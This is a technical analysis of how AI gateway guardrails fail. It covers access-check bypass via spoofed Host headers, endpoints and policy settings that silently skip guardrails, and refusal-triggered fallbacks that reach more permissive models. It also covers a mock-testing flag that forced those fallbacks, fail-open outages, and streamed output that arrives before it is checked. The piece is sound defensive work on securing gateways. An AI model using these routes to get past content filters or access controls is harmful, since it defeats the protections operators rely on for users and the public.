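Even when the access check and the router read the same path, they can apply different rules to it, for example when removing a prefix. The BadHost website recommends attaching the check to the function that handles the request, so that the check doesn't need to compare paths. This works as long as the attached check doesn't consult the rebuilt address. However, programmers then have to remember to add the check to every new function, whereas a check that runs in front of the whole application covers new routes automatically.

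### Protection that depended on a proxy

Many organizations put a reverse proxy, such as nginx or a service like Cloudflare, between the internet and their applications. A proxy could block the LiteLLM bypass if it rejected malformed Host headers or replaced them with a known site name, but it might not help if it passed the client's header through unchanged.

The published advice differs on how much to rely on this. GitLab's copy of LiteLLM's advisory states that "most deployments are not affected" and that any layer which validates or normalizes the header blocks the bypass. LiteLLM's longer notice warns that the protection depends on the configuration and calls filtering at the proxy a stopgap until the operator upgrades. The BadHost website says without qualification that a proxy protects an application. OSTIF notes that nginx, Apache and Cloudflare reject its test request by default,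 but it tells operators to verify their own setup and specifically to test front ends that accept HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's protocol.

The careful version is the better guide because "most deployments" is given without a count, and AI servers often run without a proxy. Secwest observes that people routinely expose them directly on laboratory networks and workstations. Even a strict proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it, so a client inside the network that can contact the gateway directly bypasses the proxy.

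An operator could therefore run the vulnerable LiteLLM version safely without knowing why it was safe. The gateway's protection depended on the configuration of a separate proxy, which another team might control. Replacing the proxy or changing how it forwarded the Host header would remove LiteLLM's access control, even though LiteLLM itself had not changed and its own tests still passed.

### The same failure in Next.js

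This kind of failure is older than LLM gateways. Next.js, a JavaScript framework for building websites, had a similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-29927. Developers can put an access check in Next.js middleware, which is code that runs before the requested page. According to Vercel, which maintains Next.js, the framework marked its own internal requests with a header so that middleware wouldn't trigger itself in an endless loop. Next.js didn't verify that the header came from inside, so an outside client could send it and get the page without the middleware running.

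LiteLLM ran its access check on the wrong path, while Next.js skipped the check entirely. Both systems let a client-controlled header influence an access decision, and in both the router still delivered the request. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the Next.js flaw as critical, at 9.1, and fixed in versions 12.3.5, 13.5.9, 14.2.25 and 15.2.3. For sites that couldn't upgrade, it recommends blocking outside requests that carry the internal header before they reach the application, so protection again depends on whatever sits in front of the application.

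The official entry for Starlette's flaw classifies it as "inconsistent interpretation of HTTP requests". This category is well enough established that researchers have built tools to search for such inconsistencies between HTTP servers. LiteLLM's entry classifies the same mismatch as spoofing, which describes what the client does but not the inconsistency that lets the spoofing succeed.

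## Routes and settings on which a configured guardrail does not run

In the cases below, the gateway never calls the guardrail, much as Next.js skipped its access check. This differs from LiteLLM's empty scans, where the guardrails did run. The operator has defined the guardrail, entered the vendor's key and tested it, but whether it runs on a given request depends on settings for the caller, the model, the endpoint and the request itself.

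### Where gateways attach guardrails

LiteLLM lets operators attach guardrails at five levels.

| Level | What the guardrail covers | Where the operator sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gateway | Every request, with exceptions described below | The guardrail's "default_on" setting, or a policy that applies to everyone |
| Team or key | Requests from one team or with one key | The team's or key's settings |
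| Model | Requests that a particular model handles | The deployment's settings, or a policy |
| Single request | That request only | A list in the request body |
| Endpoint | Requests to one address | The pass-through endpoint's settings |

A new guardrail in LiteLLM doesn't run on every request through the gateway unless the operator turns on "default_on". Fiddler advises LiteLLM users to set it explicitly, because LiteLLM treats a missing value as "false" and then contacts Fiddler only when a request names Fiddler's guardrail. If the setting is on, the guardrail runs even when the request lists other guardrails or sends an empty list.

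Operators can also group guardrails into policies. According to LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies*, every policy that matches a request normally applies its guardrails. If a company-wide policy masks personal data and the finance team's policy adds a compliance check, both apply to the finance team's requests. LiteLLM runs policies from broadest to narrowest, so a company-wide block takes effect before a model-specific policy runs.

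Narrower policies can also remove guardrails. In one of LiteLLM's examples, the policy for an internal testing team inherits the company-wide policy but removes masking. The company-wide policy still matches the team's requests, and adding the two policies together would leave masking on. But the stated result is no masking for that team, so the removal must override the company-wide policy.

Another setting lets an operator mark a policy as a default, which runs only when no ordinary policy applies. Adding an ordinary policy can therefore stop the default policy's guardrails from running. Suppose the company's standard guardrails are in a default policy, and someone later gives the finance team a policy that only adds an audit log. The finance team's requests now match an ordinary policy, so the standard guardrails no longer run on those requests unless the new policy inherits them.

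In AISIX, defining a guardrail and attaching it are separate steps, and a guardrail without an attachment inspects nothing. If an operator deletes the team a guardrail is attached to, the attachment is deleted too. The guardrail remains in the configuration, the dashboard marks it "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning. Adding a model can also stop a guardrail from inspecting requests it used to cover. A guardrail attached to "openai/*" covers every model the wildcard entry serves, but if the operator later adds a separate entry for one of those models, requests for it no longer match the wildcard.

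A misspelled name can also keep a guardrail from running. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has rejected unknown guardrail names when someone adds them to a key or team. It still accepts an edit that resends the stored name of a deleted guardrail, so a key's settings can list a guardrail that no longer exists.

### Endpoints that run no guardrails

LiteLLM describes a default-on guardrail as running "on every request", but pass-through endpoints are an exception. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, a pass-through endpoint that an operator adds runs no guardrails until the operator lists at least one in the endpoint's settings. Listing one also turns on the guardrails attached to the caller's organization, team and key. If an operator adds an endpoint for a reranking service, which sorts documents by relevance, and lists no guardrail for it, a team's guardrail might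 therefore screen the team's chat messages but not its reranking requests.

This default was still in place in July 2026, according to a Chinese translation of the documentation, LiteLLM's *Pass-Through 端點上的防護欄*. It is less clear whether the default also applies to LiteLLM's built-in pass-through routes to providers such as Amazon Bedrock. By November, LiteLLM's documentation said that a guardrail set to run only on streamed requests, or only on ordinary ones, keeps that restriction on Bedrock pass-through requests. Guardrails can evidently run on those requests, but this doesn't establish whether they run without being enabled.

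The September 2026 release notes for LiteLLM *v1.101.0rc1* list a fix for pass-through requests that failed with a server error when a guardrail ran before the call. An operator would have noticed that fault quickly.

By default, LiteLLM sends an enabled guardrail the entire request, but operators can limit it to particular fields. In one example, the guardrail receives only the "query" field of a reranking request. The documents, which could contain far more personal data than the query, go to the provider unscanned.

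Portkey, another gateway, publishes a list of endpoints that never run guardrails. The list, last modified on October 28, 2026, includes every endpoint under Portkey's Assistants, audio, image, file, batch and fine-tuning addresses. For some of these endpoints, the table compares Portkey with AISIX, when an operator has attached guardrails, and with LiteLLM's list of endpoints for its Generic Guardrail API.

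| Endpoint | Portkey | AISIX | LiteLLM's Generic Guardrail API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Nothing | The prompt | Supported |
| Text to speech | Nothing | The input text | Supported |
| Audio transcription | Nothing | The optional prompt and the transcript | Supported |
| Batch jobs | Nothing | Request and response bodies | Not listed |
| File uploads and downloads | Nothing | Nothing | Not listed |

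Portkey says it runs guardrails only where it can extract text from a model's input or output. This makes sense for two other entries on its list, the endpoints that list models and fill in prompt templates, because neither calls a model. It is a weaker reason for skipping image generation and text to speech, because both take text as input and the other two gateways can scan it.

In OpenAI's batch format, the application first uploads a file of prompts, and the batch request only refers to that file. AISIX scans the batch request but not the upload, so the prompts go unscanned. AISIX's guidance is for operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

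Even on supported endpoints, Portkey's input guardrails read only the last message and ignore images. If a model calls two tools and each result comes back in its own message, the guardrail reads only the second result. AISIX reads every message by default. It also has a narrower setting that reads every message after the model's last one, which would include both results.

Coverage can also change quickly. In July 2026, LiteLLM listed its current Lakera integration as supporting only Chat Completions. By version 1.110.3, as described earlier, the integration also screened parts of Responses requests. Operators who checked the list in July would have reached a different conclusion about its coverage from those who checked in November.

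### A model's guardrail that ignored ordinary replies

Attaching a guardrail to a specific model is useful when an organization runs one model on its own servers and rents another, since the rented model may need a check that the in-house one doesn't. michelligabriele (2026) reported in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* that LiteLLM applied such a guardrail to a model's streamed replies but not to its non-streamed ones. LiteLLM merged the fix, pull request 23774, on March 18, 2026.

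LiteLLM keeps a list of guardrail names with each request and checks whether a guardrail's name is on the list before calling that guardrail. If the application names a guardrail in the request, the name is available immediately. The names of a model's guardrails are available only after the router has chosen a deployment, because deployments that share a model name can have different settings.

LiteLLM therefore has a helper function that looks up the chosen deployment and adds its guardrails to the list. The code for streamed replies called this helper before running the output guardrails. The guardrail, the router and the helper all worked, but the code for ordinary replies did not call the helper, so the list lacked the model's guardrails and LiteLLM returned the reply unchecked.

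An operator could easily have tested this setup and found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only when the reply was not streamed and the guardrail was named only in the model's settings. The guardrail ran in a streaming chat window. It also ran if the tester named it in the request, because that put its name on the list without the helper.

The repair added five lines so that ordinary replies go through the same helper. It also added eight tests of the helper and two of the code that had failed to call it. One of those two checks that a model's guardrail runs on an ordinary reply, and the other checks that an unrelated guardrail does not.

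LiteLLM first patched input checks that didn't run, then needed a separate patch for output checks with the same problem. A later release, *v1.87.4*, stops a model's input guardrail from running more than once per request. Running a guardrail twice wastes time and money but doesn't let anything past it.

AISIX avoids the late lookup by choosing guardrails before it picks a deployment. It chooses them using the model name that the caller sent and keeps the same guardrails for the whole request. But if the name refers to a group of models, only the group's guardrails run. If an operator attaches a guardrail to a model and later adds that model to a group, the guardrail screens requests that name the model but not requests that reach it through the group.

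AISIX's rule is easier to apply consistently because the gateway can resolve it at the start. LiteLLM's rule is probably closer to what an operator expects when attaching a guardrail to a model, but it works only if every path that needs the lookup performs it.

### A safety check that only the test endpoint applied

The second case concerns a check on the guardrails themselves. LiteLLM's Custom Code Guardrails let operators write their own checks in Python, which the gateway runs. Because the gateway also holds secrets such as providers' keys, it needs to validate the code and run it in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach.

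LiteLLM's endpoint for testing custom guardrails applied protections against unsafe code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), the production endpoints for creating and updating guardrails did not apply the same protections. Code that the test endpoint rejected could therefore run in production with access to the gateway's secrets. An administrator who saw the test endpoint reject unsafe code could reasonably assume that the production endpoints would too.

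GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), published on July 22, lists every LiteLLM version before 1.82.0 as affected. It rates the flaw 4.7 out of 10 (medium), while OSV lists a score of 2.1 (low) under a newer version of the scoring system. Both scores are based on the assumption that only a highly privileged user could submit the code. That assumption can fail if the operator never set a master key, because LiteLLM might then treat ordinary callers as administrators. For operators who can't upgrade, LiteLLM recommends setting a master key and letting only trusted administrators create or update guardrails.

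Both this flaw and pull request 23774 show why a passing test is evidence only about the path it used. Testing a model's guardrail with a streamed reply and submitting unsafe code to the test endpoint were valid tests of those paths, but neither covered the path that production requests took.

LiteLLM's tool for testing policies has a similar limit. It lists the guardrails that the policies would select for a given team, key, model or tag. This is a good way to catch a default policy that no longer applies. But the inputs don't include the endpoint or whether the reply will be streamed, so the tool can't confirm that the code on a particular path will call the selected guardrails.

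### Opt-in or on by default

There are good reasons to make guardrails opt-in. Many of them call an outside service, which adds delay and may charge for each check. Checking a reply can also use a lot of memory. On pass-through endpoints, LiteLLM holds JSON replies in memory so that guardrails and spending logs can read them. It used to hold large binary downloads too, but now streams them in pieces because holding them used too much memory.

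Some payloads also have no text to check. For example, Portkey runs only input guardrails on embedding requests, because the output is a list of numbers that represents the input text. Sending such payloads to a text guardrail would add overhead without protecting anyone. Turning guardrails on during an upgrade could also break working applications.

The argument for turning guardrails on by default is that, as with format conversion, people complain about slow or broken requests but rarely notice a missing check. Saltzer and Schroeder argued similarly in 1975 that an access system that requires explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon notice, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing it.

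For endpoints that carry text, the second argument is stronger. Cost and delay are good reasons to let operators exempt an endpoint, and an operator who does so knows about the exemption. But an operator who adds a pass-through endpoint to LiteLLM may never learn that the company-wide guardrail doesn't apply there. WSO2's *Policies overview* describes a gateway where a global guardrail runs on every endpoint and a narrower one runs only where the operator attaches it.

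### Evidence that a guardrail ran

Settings don't show whether a guardrail ran, so gateways also report what happened on each request. LiteLLM's replies include an "x-litellm-applied-guardrails" header that lists the guardrails that ran. Two more headers list the policies that matched and the reason for each match. If a policy matched but its guardrails are missing from the first header, the settings selected guardrails that the gateway didn't run.

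Applications can request more detail by setting "include_guardrail_response" to true. LiteLLM then adds a record of each guardrail's name, status, timing and place in the request's path. If no guardrail ran, the record is an empty list, so an omission is easy to detect. Streamed replies don't include this record. Neither a header nor a record shows what text the guardrail received, so they wouldn't necessarily have exposed the empty scans.

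Logs are useful for checking past traffic, but they have sometimes been wrong or incomplete. Before the September 2026 release, LiteLLM could log a request's guardrail status as a success even though a later guardrail had blocked the request. It now logs the most serious result from all the guardrails. The same release fixed message redaction, which had blanked the guardrail record in the data LiteLLM sends to Datadog, a monitoring service. Redaction now removes only the four fields that could contain the user's text and keeps the guardrail's name, status and timing.

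Other gateways make it harder to tell whether a guardrail ran. When Portkey waits for a check before proceeding, it returns status code 446 if the check fails and the request is blocked, or 246 if the check fails but the request may continue. Requests that pass get the provider's usual status code, as do requests to endpoints without guardrails. AISIX records a reason when a guardrail can't complete its check and the gateway lets the request through. But it never screens file uploads or downloads, and it leaves the guardrail fields in their usage records empty. Attaching a stricter guardrail doesn't change that or produce a warning.

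## Retries and fallbacks after a refusal or a guardrail outage

A content filter can receive a whole request and correctly reject it, but the rejection has no effect if the gateway treats it as a service failure and sends the request to another model. A guardrail can also return no verdict because the service behind it is down. The gateway must then either let the text through unchecked or refuse the request.

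### How a gateway sorts failures

A timeout, a rate limit, an overlong prompt and a refusal all leave the application without an answer, but they need different handling. Waiting and retrying often fixes a timeout or a rate limit. An overlong prompt needs a model with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A refusal isn't a malfunction, and whether the application should do anything further is a policy decision.

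According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, once LiteLLM's retries run out, the type of error determines which list of fallback models it uses.

| Failure | Fallback list in LiteLLM |
|---|---|
| Prompt too long | "context_window_fallbacks" |
| Content-policy refusal | "content_policy_fallbacks" |
| Rate limits, server errors and everything else | "fallbacks" |

With separate lists, an operator can send outages to a backup provider without sending refusals there too, but the separation may not be complete. If no rule matches an overlong prompt, LiteLLM uses the general list. Whether it does the same for a refusal is less clear, because LiteLLM describes the general list as covering "all remaining errors" in one place and "all errors" in another. An operator who wants refusals to stand should test whether an empty content-policy list is enough.

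LiteLLM also has to classify each failure correctly. Its *Exception Mapping* lists overlong prompts and content-policy violations as special cases of the same "bad request" error. LiteLLM's documentation gives an example of a mislabeled failure, in which a very long test prompt exceeds an Azure deployment's rate limit but the gateway reports a context-window error.

Other software in the chain may also retry. LiteLLM's router turns off retries in providers' software libraries so that it can control retries itself. For Cerebras, LiteLLM failed to pass that setting on, so the library used its default of two retries. Until LiteLLM *v1.100.0* fixed this, one attempt by the router could result in three calls to Cerebras. The extra calls added delay and expense but went to the same provider.

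OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one address, treats refusals like other failures by default. In OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the caller lists models in order of preference, and any error, such as an overlong prompt, a rate limit, downtime or a moderation flag, can send the request to the next model. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, so the caller can check whether a fallback happened.

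### A refusal that looks like an error

Systems have no common way to report a refusal. Web servers begin each reply with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean that the server failed. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each with a different format. According to a reply in the GitHub discussion *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, Azure OpenAI uses one code for a filtered prompt and another for a filtered answer. MuleSoft, AISIX and the guardrail in LiteLLM's *Straiker* use other codes.

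| Source of the refusal | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety classifier | 200, with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Anthropic's input validation | 400 |
| The Claude model itself | An ordinary text reply |
| Azure OpenAI's filter, on a prompt | 400 |
| Azure OpenAI's filter, on an answer | 200, with a finish reason |
| Straiker's guardrail in LiteLLM | 400 |
| MuleSoft's gateway | 403 |
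| AISIX, on most routes | 422 |

In LiteLLM's example of a request that Straiker blocks, the error has the type "None" and the code 400, which LiteLLM also uses for malformed requests. Only the message, "Content violates policy", shows that a guardrail blocked the request. A program that reads only the code can't distinguish the block from other failures, and many programs respond to a failure by trying again elsewhere. If the program sends the blocked request to another model, the guardrail and the retry code have both worked correctly, but the gateway has lost the enforcement property, which requires a blocked request to go no further.

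Programmers sometimes deliberately turn refusals into errors. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes an option that raises an error whenever a content filter stops a reply, even if the reply contains text explaining the refusal. This makes refusals hard to overlook, but it also sends them through whatever code handles errors. LiteLLM once accidentally raised an error when OpenAI's filter stopped a streamed reply, until *fix(utils.py): don't raise error on openai content filter during streaming* made the gateway pass the reply through unchanged.

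Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) tool for evaluating models, also has an option that turns refusals into errors. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the error can disappear if the program under test catches exceptions too broadly. Without the option, a refused test usually scores zero, the same as a failed one.

Reporting a refusal as a success, however, hides it from monitoring based on error rates. Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason and count refusals separately. This is the best of these arrangements because the application can read the decision from the stop reason instead of inferring it from a status code or the wording of a message.

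### Anthropic's fallback for refusals

Anthropic has built a fallback specifically for refusals. Claude Fable 5 and several related models have safety classifiers, separate AI systems that can decline a request in areas such as offensive cybersecurity and biology. In Inspect, an evaluator can name up to three fallback models. If a classifier declines the request, Anthropic's servers try those models in order within the same call, and the refusal stands only if they all decline.

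Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* confirms that only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback. By design, rate limits, overloads and server errors go back to the application unchanged. If a fallback model is itself rate limited or overloaded, Anthropic doesn't try it, and the refusal stands. LiteLLM's general list, by contrast, is mainly for outages.

Because of limits in Anthropic's service, Inspect ignores the fallback option, with a warning, in batch mode and on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that Anthropic doesn't offer the setting on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry and rejects it in batches. A batch item that includes the setting returns an error. By autumn, Anthropic also offered the setting on a version of its Google Cloud service that it manages itself. When Inspect ignores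 the option, the refusal stands, so the user doesn't get an answer but loses no protection.

Callers can choose a fallback model only from a list of permitted targets that Anthropic publishes for each model. Inspect's documentation names Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target for Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists Opus 5 as well. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, which Anthropic sets for each model and policy area according to the model's capabilities. If those safeguards also block the request, the user gets a refusal.

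The fallback model also depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, offensive cybersecurity requests go from Fable to Opus 4.8, while requests about biology or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* classes these attempts as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests flagged as distillation fell back to Opus 4.8, so the company has since removed the fallback for at least part of that category.

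Anthropic marks each handoff in the reply and names the model that answered. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes an outcry over an earlier policy of limiting Fable's effectiveness on frontier-model development without telling the user. Anthropic apologized and replaced the policy with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Inspect counts the handoffs in each test so that evaluators can separate the two models' answers. Evaluators can't rely only on the marker in the reply, because after a fallback Anthropic may send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns have no marker because no model declined them, but the usage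 record still shows which model ran.

OpenRouter accepts a "fallbacks" setting in the same format as Anthropic's, but it does the routing itself and also falls back on rate limits and downtime. If an application switches from Anthropic's address to OpenRouter's, the same request can therefore trigger fallbacks under different conditions. Anthropic's list of permitted fallback targets presumably doesn't apply on OpenRouter.

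### Whether a refusal should lead to another model

Fallback recovers harmless requests that a filter wrongly refused. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material the user didn't write, so a document the user merely opened can trigger a refusal. Anthropic calls an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable".

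Another argument for automatic fallback is that a caller who may use both models could have sent the request to the second one in the first place, so fallback only saves them a step.

The objection to fallback is that the most permissive model in the list determines whether a request is refused. If *Rᵢ* is the set of requests that model *i* refuses, and the chain tries the next model after every refusal, then the chain refuses only the requests in *R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ*, which every model refuses. Adding a model can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

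If three models' filters make mistakes independently, the chain's refusal rate is the product of the three invented rates below.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 90% | 60% | 51.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.004% |

The chain almost eliminates wrongful refusals, but it refuses fewer harmful requests than even the weakest filter alone. Real filters are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to agree on blatant cases. If the first two models refuse everything that the third refuses, the chain refuses 60% of harmful requests, which is the same as the third model and the most the chain can achieve.

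The right position depends on the reason for the refusal. Anthropic restricts Fable 5 partly because it could give an attacker more help than other sources. A less capable model gives less help with the same question, so it can reasonably have looser safeguards. In that case, the fallback is meant to let the second model decide whether to answer. This holds as long as Anthropic has judged that model's capabilities correctly and callers can't choose a fallback model outside the permitted list.

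The objection holds when the refusal is based on a rule about the content. If a hospital forbids staff from sending patient records to any outside model, the rule applies to the second model as well as the first. The objection also holds when an operator has chosen the first model for its filters and users can supply their own list.

OpenRouter's default is therefore reasonable for a developer who selects the models and may use any of them, but a poor fit for a company that relies on the first model's moderation to protect the public. LiteLLM's separate list is a better starting point for such a company because it makes fallback after a refusal an explicit choice. The operator still has to know how the second model's filters compare with the first's.

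### When the guardrail can't be reached

Many guardrails run as outside services that have outages. Straiker's guardrail checks prompts and replies for attacks and private data. By default, LiteLLM waits up to five seconds for each attempt to contact Straiker and retries up to twice after network errors, rate limits and certain server errors. If all three attempts take the full five seconds, the request waits more than 15 seconds before the model starts, so an application that gives up after 10 seconds never gets the result.

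Once the retries run out, the gateway either fails open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fails closed, which stops it. If a guardrail service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which the application either runs without the check or is unavailable. The outage may also come at a busy time, since hitting a rate limit counts as a failure.

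Straiker's integration fails closed by default. LiteLLM's documentation recommends keeping that setting for the check before the model call, so that unscreened traffic can't reach the model. For the check on the reply, it recommends failing open, so that an outage doesn't block an answer the model has already produced.

The recommendation to fail open on replies, letting them through unchecked when the guardrail is down, suits a general chatbot better than an application that handles private records. A prompt can pass inspection and still lead the model to reveal someone's address, which only a check on the reply would catch. Straiker also inspects tool calls, so failing open on replies could let an agent act on a call that the guardrail would have blocked. Generating the reply has already cost money, but blocking it can still prevent harm because the user hasn't seen it and no tool has acted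 on it.

Before version 0.11.0, AISIX's "fail_open" setting defaulted to true, so a request went through unscanned when the guardrail's service was unreachable. The default is now false, and AISIX returns a 422 error instead. The change affects open-source configurations that omit the setting. The enterprise edition has always stored an explicit value, so existing guardrails there behave as before.

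Another AISIX upgrade could weaken the gateway's built-in keyword and personal-data guardrails. These don't call an outside service, and "fail_open" used to have no effect on them. The setting now also covers requests that the gateway can't read. If an operator had already set it to true, these guardrails stop refusing unreadable requests after the upgrade, even with no change to the configuration. AISIX advises operators to review these settings before upgrading.

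A guardrail outage can also look like a refusal. When an AISIX guardrail can't evaluate a reply, one of the documented errors has the type "content_filter", the same type as a policy block, and only its code, "guardrail_unavailable", distinguishes it. If an application responds to content-filter errors by contacting another provider directly, an outage could therefore cause it to send that provider unchecked text. Operators can distinguish the two in AISIX's metrics, which label each failure with its cause.

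### What a second attempt must check again

A fallback can be unsafe even without a refusal. When a provider is down, the second attempt may change the model, the company that runs it, its filters and the message format. Any approval that depended on one of these needs another check.

Access control is the clearest case of a check that a fallback can bypass. Earlier LiteLLM releases ran a fallback even when the caller had no permission to use the fallback model. The gateway checked the caller's key against the requested model and the router found a working replacement, but neither checked whether the key allowed the replacement. LiteLLM now checks the permissions of the key, team and project for every fallback target, and skips any target that the caller may not use or whose permissions it can't look up. Operators can turn this check off.

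Budget checks had the same weakness. LiteLLM exempts free models from these checks, so a user who had spent their allowance could still request one. If that model failed, the gateway could fall back to a paid model and bill for it. LiteLLM now checks the key's and the user's budgets before each fallback, but it doesn't recheck some others, such as a team's overall limit. Simultaneous fallbacks can also still exceed a cap because the check doesn't reserve money.

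Filters are harder to recheck because many belong to the provider. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists one filter that customers can configure and others they can't, including one that stops replies containing sensitive personal information. If a gateway moves a request from Google to another provider, Google's filters no longer apply, and the new provider may not have an equivalent. An operator who needs that protection on every attempt has to put it in the gateway, because a fallback may use a model that the original guardrail isn't attached to.

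Whether a setting carries over to a fallback can also depend on where it was set. OpenAI sells a cheaper, slower service tier called Flex. If the operator sets the tier on each deployment, LiteLLM can fall back from Flex to the standard tier. If the caller sets it in the request, the setting can carry over to the fallback, so that both attempts use Flex. This example concerns cost and speed, but operators also need to know whether a safety setting is attached to the request and carries over, or is attached to the original deployment and does not.

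Falling back to another provider may lose part of the conversation. Some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form and expect the application to send it back on the next turn. Another provider can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes the encrypted part before the fallback. It keeps a readable summary for OpenAI's Responses format but drops Anthropic's reasoning blocks entirely. The second model then reasons from scratch and may reach a different conclusion about the same request.

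Anthropic's API checks compatibility earlier. When the caller names fallback models, the request generally has to be valid for all of them, and the API rejects it at the start if one lacks a feature the request uses. This can cause an unnecessary error if the first model would have answered, but it avoids discovering the problem halfway through.

A retry might also repeat actions that the first attempt already took. The June version of Anthropic's documentation states that if a classifier declines a request after Anthropic's servers have run a tool, such as code execution, the API returns the refusal instead of trying another model.

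### Simulated failures on a live gateway

Real outages are rare and hard to schedule, so LiteLLM added a way to simulate them. LiteLLM's *feat(router.py): support mock testing fallbacks flag on router* let programmers set a "mock_testing_fallbacks" flag on a call, which made the router raise an exception and run the fallback. LiteLLM also has flags that simulate overlong prompts and content-policy refusals.

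The flag is harmless when a programmer uses the router in their own code. But if a shared gateway applies the flag when it appears in a request, anyone with a key can make a healthy model appear to have failed. The request then moves to the fallback, avoiding the filters on the model the operator put first. In a release that also lacked the access check on fallbacks, the caller could have reached a model their key didn't cover.

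Since version 1.85.0, released in May 2026, LiteLLM has removed all three flags from requests to the gateway. LiteLLM's *v1.85.0* describes the change only as tightening "mock-testing trust". CodSpeed's *chore(proxy): tighten router-settings-override and mock-testing trust*, a performance report on the same change, lists a commit that adds the flags to a "strip list". According to LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, the previous release began removing "untrusted" control fields from clients' requests, including one that replaces the model's answer with a prepared one, unless an administrator allows it for that key or team.

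Callers can still turn fallbacks off for a request, which can only reduce the number of models that receive it. Operators who want to test a fallback through the gateway now have to cause a real provider error outside production. For a content-policy fallback, they need a test request that the provider rejects.

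## Output checks on streamed answers

Whenever an application asks for streaming, a guardrail that checks the whole reply can correctly flag it for blocking only after the user has seen the text. The gateway can't take back anything it has already sent.

### How a reply arrives in pieces

For an ordinary reply, the gateway has the full answer before it sends anything, so it can send an error instead. For a streamed reply, it first sends the success code, 200, then keeps the connection open and sends a series of events, each with a few characters or words.

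LangWatch, whose gateway offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, documents how they differ. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, each event is a line that starts with "data:", and a line containing the word "DONE" closes the stream. Anthropic's format uses named events, where "message_start" opens the reply, "content_block_delta" adds to it, and "message_stop" ends it.

An output guardrail written for complete answers returns a verdict and relies on the gateway to withhold the answer if the verdict is "block". With streaming, the gateway may have already sent the whole answer by the time it receives the verdict, and it can no longer change the HTTP 200 status to an error code.

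### A phone number in two pieces

Suppose a filter looks for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. The model writes "You can reach the library on 555-0142 until nine", and the sentence arrives in two pieces.

| Piece | Match in this piece alone | Match in all the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| "You can reach the library on 555-0" | No | No |
| "142 until nine" | No | Yes |

A filter that checks each piece separately never finds the number. A filter that checks all the text so far finds it in time only if the gateway runs the filter before sending the second piece, and by then the user has already seen "555-0".

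*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a production filter that tracks how much of each pattern has matched so far and withholds whichever piece completes a match. Saving the last few characters of each piece would be simpler, and seven characters would be enough for this phone number, but some patterns have no maximum length. For example, a rule might match "call" and "extension" on the same line with anything in between, and a long enough gap would exceed any fixed number of saved characters.

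Incomplete text can also cause a false match. Suppose the rule requires the number to end after the fourth digit. "555-0142" matches if the piece stops there, but the next piece might begin with a "7", making it a longer reference number that the rule allows. Frost's filter checks only the text it has received, so it would block the reply if the "2" and the "7" arrived separately but let it through if they arrived together. Frost writes that with the filter, it doesn't matter how a provider divides the text, but this isn't quite true for rules about where a word or number ends.

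To test the filter, Frost divided text in 101,653 ways and compared the filter's decisions with those from rescanning everything at each step. The Python and TypeScript versions both matched the rescans every time. This is good evidence that the filter applies its rules faithfully, but it doesn't show that the rules catch harmful text.

### Hold everything, scan at intervals or report afterwards

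LiteLLM's integration with Straiker is the most cautious of three documented designs. LiteLLM holds the streamed pieces until the reply is complete, sends the full text to Straiker, and releases it only if it passes. Operators can't change this. The user sees no part of a blocked reply, but loses the benefit of streaming because even an acceptable reply doesn't appear until it has been fully written and checked.

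Holding the reply also requires the gateway to reassemble the pieces. LiteLLM used to forward some Chat Completions streams unscanned because it couldn't assemble them for Model Armor, a Google guardrail. According to the release notes for LiteLLM 1.101.0rc1, it now refuses those streams unless the operator sets "fail_on_error" to false.

Cisco AI Defense takes a middle course in its DefenseClaw gateway. In blocking mode, DefenseClaw holds the first 1,024 bytes of text, roughly 170 English words, and scans them before releasing anything. It holds a shorter reply until it is complete. If the reply is longer, DefenseClaw scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. It appears to forward the text between scans, so a phone number late in a reply could reach the user before the next scan finds it.

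These scans use only fixed patterns, because asking another language model to judge each piece would be too slow. DefenseClaw runs its regular inspection once the text is complete. A forbidden answer that matches none of the patterns could therefore be on the user's screen before that inspection begins.

DefenseClaw treats tool calls more strictly, holding them until the stream has ended and they have passed inspection. This distinction is sensible because, while a person can use part of an answer, an application needs the whole tool call before it can run it, so holding the call adds little delay. Releasing a call too early could also do more harm, because the application might delete a file or send a payment.

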